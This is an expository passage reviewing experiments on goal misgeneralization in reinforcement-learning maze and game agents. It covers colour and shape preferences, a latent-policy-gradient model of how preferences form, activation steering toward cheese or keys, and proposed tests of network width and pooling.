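The first 100 agents were trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When it was a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

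The likely explanation is how the image stores colour. The agent receives separate grids for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line and goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these are the agents that prefer the green line. Since the line and the gem are both bright in the green grid, these agents presumably use shape as well.

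Further tests mostly support this explanation. The background textures contain unequal amounts of each colour, which could make one grid more useful than another. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When 100 new agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

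Another 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red grid. In a test with a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly between the two, although the yellow line looks the same as the training line in the red grid. This split remains unexplained. Some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, perhaps mistaking them for walls, and they may have avoided the yellow line as well because yellow contains green.

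Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Some behaviors were very rare. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another performed worse than random play when both lines were red, green or blue. If a behavior occurs in one of every 500 training runs, a study that trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of including one that shows it.

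Chance seems to have mattered less in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues consistently saw the same failure across multiple random seeds. Chance may matter most when two features are about equally easy to learn, as the red and green grids are here.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Brown and Young studied the effect of training history by training agents on objects with different combinations of colour and shape. Their mazes have 8 × 8 cells of 16 × 16 pixels each, so shapes are much easier to see than in Procgen's Maze. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. Each stage of training lasts 3 million steps.

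Three colours and four shapes give 12 training objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. Their main analysis covers all 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

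Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a probability of 76%. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could describe its choices. The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, so most agents had a fairly consistent order of preference. That figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze.

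Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

These findings seem to conflict with the 89% preference for the yellow gem, but the agents in that experiment often couldn't see the line, and shapes were hard to make out at two or three pixels per cell. Brown and Young also used a network with three convolutional layers instead of the IMPALA network. The relative strength of colour and shape therefore depends on the picture and probably on the network.

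Agents often kept their early preferences after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, features found only in the first object scored much higher than they did in agents that had never trained on them.

An early preference can also prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It already tended to go to red objects, so it had little need to learn about crosses. The order of training therefore mattered when the two objects shared a feature, but didn't matter much when they had nothing in common.

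The same process could occur within a single training run on CoinRun. If an agent first learns to move right, it may have little left to gain by learning about the coin.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their model, latent policy gradients, represents the agent with ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. It describes each object with a list φ that marks which of the ten colours and shapes the object has. The object's value is

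v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w to increase

p + τh(p),

where h(p) is a measure of uncertainty that is highest when p is one half. The second term represents imperfect training, and its weight τ determines where learning stops, at v = 1/τ. In a second stage, the simulation continues from the w that the first stage produced. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the agents' choices. That makes 57 numbers in total, which all 298 agents share.

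The fitted table shows how preferences spread from one object to another. If w starts at zero and training on φ runs until v = 1/τ, another object φ′ acquires the following fraction of the training object's value:

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

With Brown and Young's fitted values, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and gives a red ring 25%. The preference for shape over colour therefore comes from the table's larger entries for crosses.

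The model also reproduces the effects of training order. Training on one object moves w in a single direction, Sᵀφ, and leaves the rest of w unchanged, so earlier preferences can persist. Training on a red diamond gives a red cross 42% of the value at which learning stops. Training on the red cross in the second stage therefore changes w only 58% as much as it would if w started at zero, which limits how much the value of crosses can rise.

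Brown and Young compared several versions of the model. The table gives each version's average prediction error, where 0 is a perfect match. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

| Version | Error on all agents | Error when predicting two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
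| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| No influence between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so early training matters. Ignoring the order makes little difference across all agents, but it matters more when the model predicts two-stage agents from one-stage agents. Fitting one value per feature directly to each agent's actual choices gives an error of 0.125, the lowest possible with one value per feature, and the full model comes fairly close to that.

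Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another random seed could have changed some of the preferences, so part of the remaining error may be due to chance. Estimating S also requires data from many trained agents. Nobody has fitted such a table for coins, walls and positions in CoinRun.

### Choosing between several targets

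An agent's goal can also depend on the situation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 test mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged.

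The agent was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, if the route from the fork to the cheese was short, and if the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line. Using all three distances, the researchers predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% if they had always predicted the cheese. For a given route length, the straight-line distance doesn't affect how many steps the agent needs, so the agent may be responding to how close the cheese looks. The researchers are less certain about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of route length.

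About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, this changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. The network therefore probably still detected the cheese when the agent ignored it.

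The agent's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner seem to be partly separate. The researchers recorded how activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go to the cheese. A similar edit made it more likely to go to the corner, and the two edits also worked when applied together. But reversing the edits didn't have the opposite effects, so they don't simply adjust the strength of each goal.

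Another group studied a smaller network that had learned to play Heist, where the agent normally needs the blue, green and red keys in that order to reach the gem. They put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a maze without locks. Only the gem earns a reward and the agent could go straight to it, but 93% of the time it went to the blue key first, as the locked levels had required.

In this network, the same channels had different activation levels depending on the target, rather than each target having its own channels. Areas that the agent still had to visit had strongly negative activations, which rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze, so its target could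 change without a general loss of skill. Most of these results come from a single saved version of one network, and some of the edits pushed activations outside their normal range.

### Whether width affects the goal

No published experiment appears to have varied a network's width and compared the resulting goals on levels where different goals would lead to different behavior, although a small study could easily go unnoticed. Cobbe and colleagues varied the width in Procgen but measured only ordinary scores.

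Wide networks can still learn proxy goals. The Maze network with 11 cheese-tracking channels has 128 channels where the standard IMPALA network has 32, a width factor of 4, yet it sometimes went to the corner. Without a narrower network for comparison, it's unclear whether width made the proxy goal more or less likely.

Width could help. A network with more channels may be more likely to have one that responds to the coin early in training, before the agent learns to just move right. If a few training levels have moved coins, a wider network may also learn from them sooner. But the benefit of faster learning could be small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 7.5 times as long in Cheese on a Dish, which only slightly reduced their tendency to pursue the dish.

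In Song and colleagues' matrix experiment, extra parameters made the policy rely more on the part of the observation that stayed the same across levels. This doesn't suggest that wider networks would learn to pursue the coin in CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so a bias towards features that work on every training level would not favor the coin over the end.

Width could also make the problem worse. If a wider network learns the easiest feature sooner, it may learn less about the coin afterwards, much as Brown and Young's agents learned little about crosses once they valued red. With a small training set, a wider network might also memorize the few levels with moved coins instead of learning a general response to them.

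A third possibility is that width does not affect the goal. In Brown and Young's model, multiplying every entry of S by the same number leaves the relative values of objects unchanged after full training. So if extra width sped up the learning of coins, walls and positions equally, the agent would learn faster but end up with the same preferences.

An experiment on this question would have to separate an agent's goal from its ability to survive. Suppose a narrow and a wide agent both ignore the coin but touch it by chance on half of the levels they survive. If the narrow agent survives 80% of levels and the wide one 96%, the wide agent collects the coin on 48% of levels instead of 40%, and reaches the end without it on 48% instead of 40%. The wide agent's goal would look better by the first measure and worse by the second, although both agents have the same goal. Testing each agent with visible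 and invisible coins would avoid this problem.

The experiment would also need many training runs. If about half the agents at a given width learned to seek the coin, the measured share would typically be off by 16 percentage points with ten runs and by 5 points with 100. Three runs per width, as in the Procgen paper, might be enough to compare average scores but would give only a rough estimate of how often each goal arises.

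### Average pooling and location proxies

Changing how the network handles position may have a more predictable effect than widening the network. Average pooling discards most information about where a pattern appears, so it might make an agent less likely to learn a location as its goal. Maze would be a good test, because the top-right corner always appears in the same part of the image when mazes are the same size.

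Trumpp and colleagues measured how pooling affected scores but didn't test whether it changed the agent's goal. Pooling also leaves some clues to position. The blank border around the picture can reveal where something is, and a channel could learn to detect the walls that meet at the corner of a maze.

Pooling would probably help less in CoinRun, because the view follows the character and an agent can learn to keep moving right without knowing its position on the screen. It can also recognize the end wall from its appearance. A useful experiment would be to train pooled and flattened networks on mazes with the cheese always in the corner, then move the cheese. If the pooled agents went to the cheese more often, and did so only when it was visible, pooling would have weakened the location proxy.
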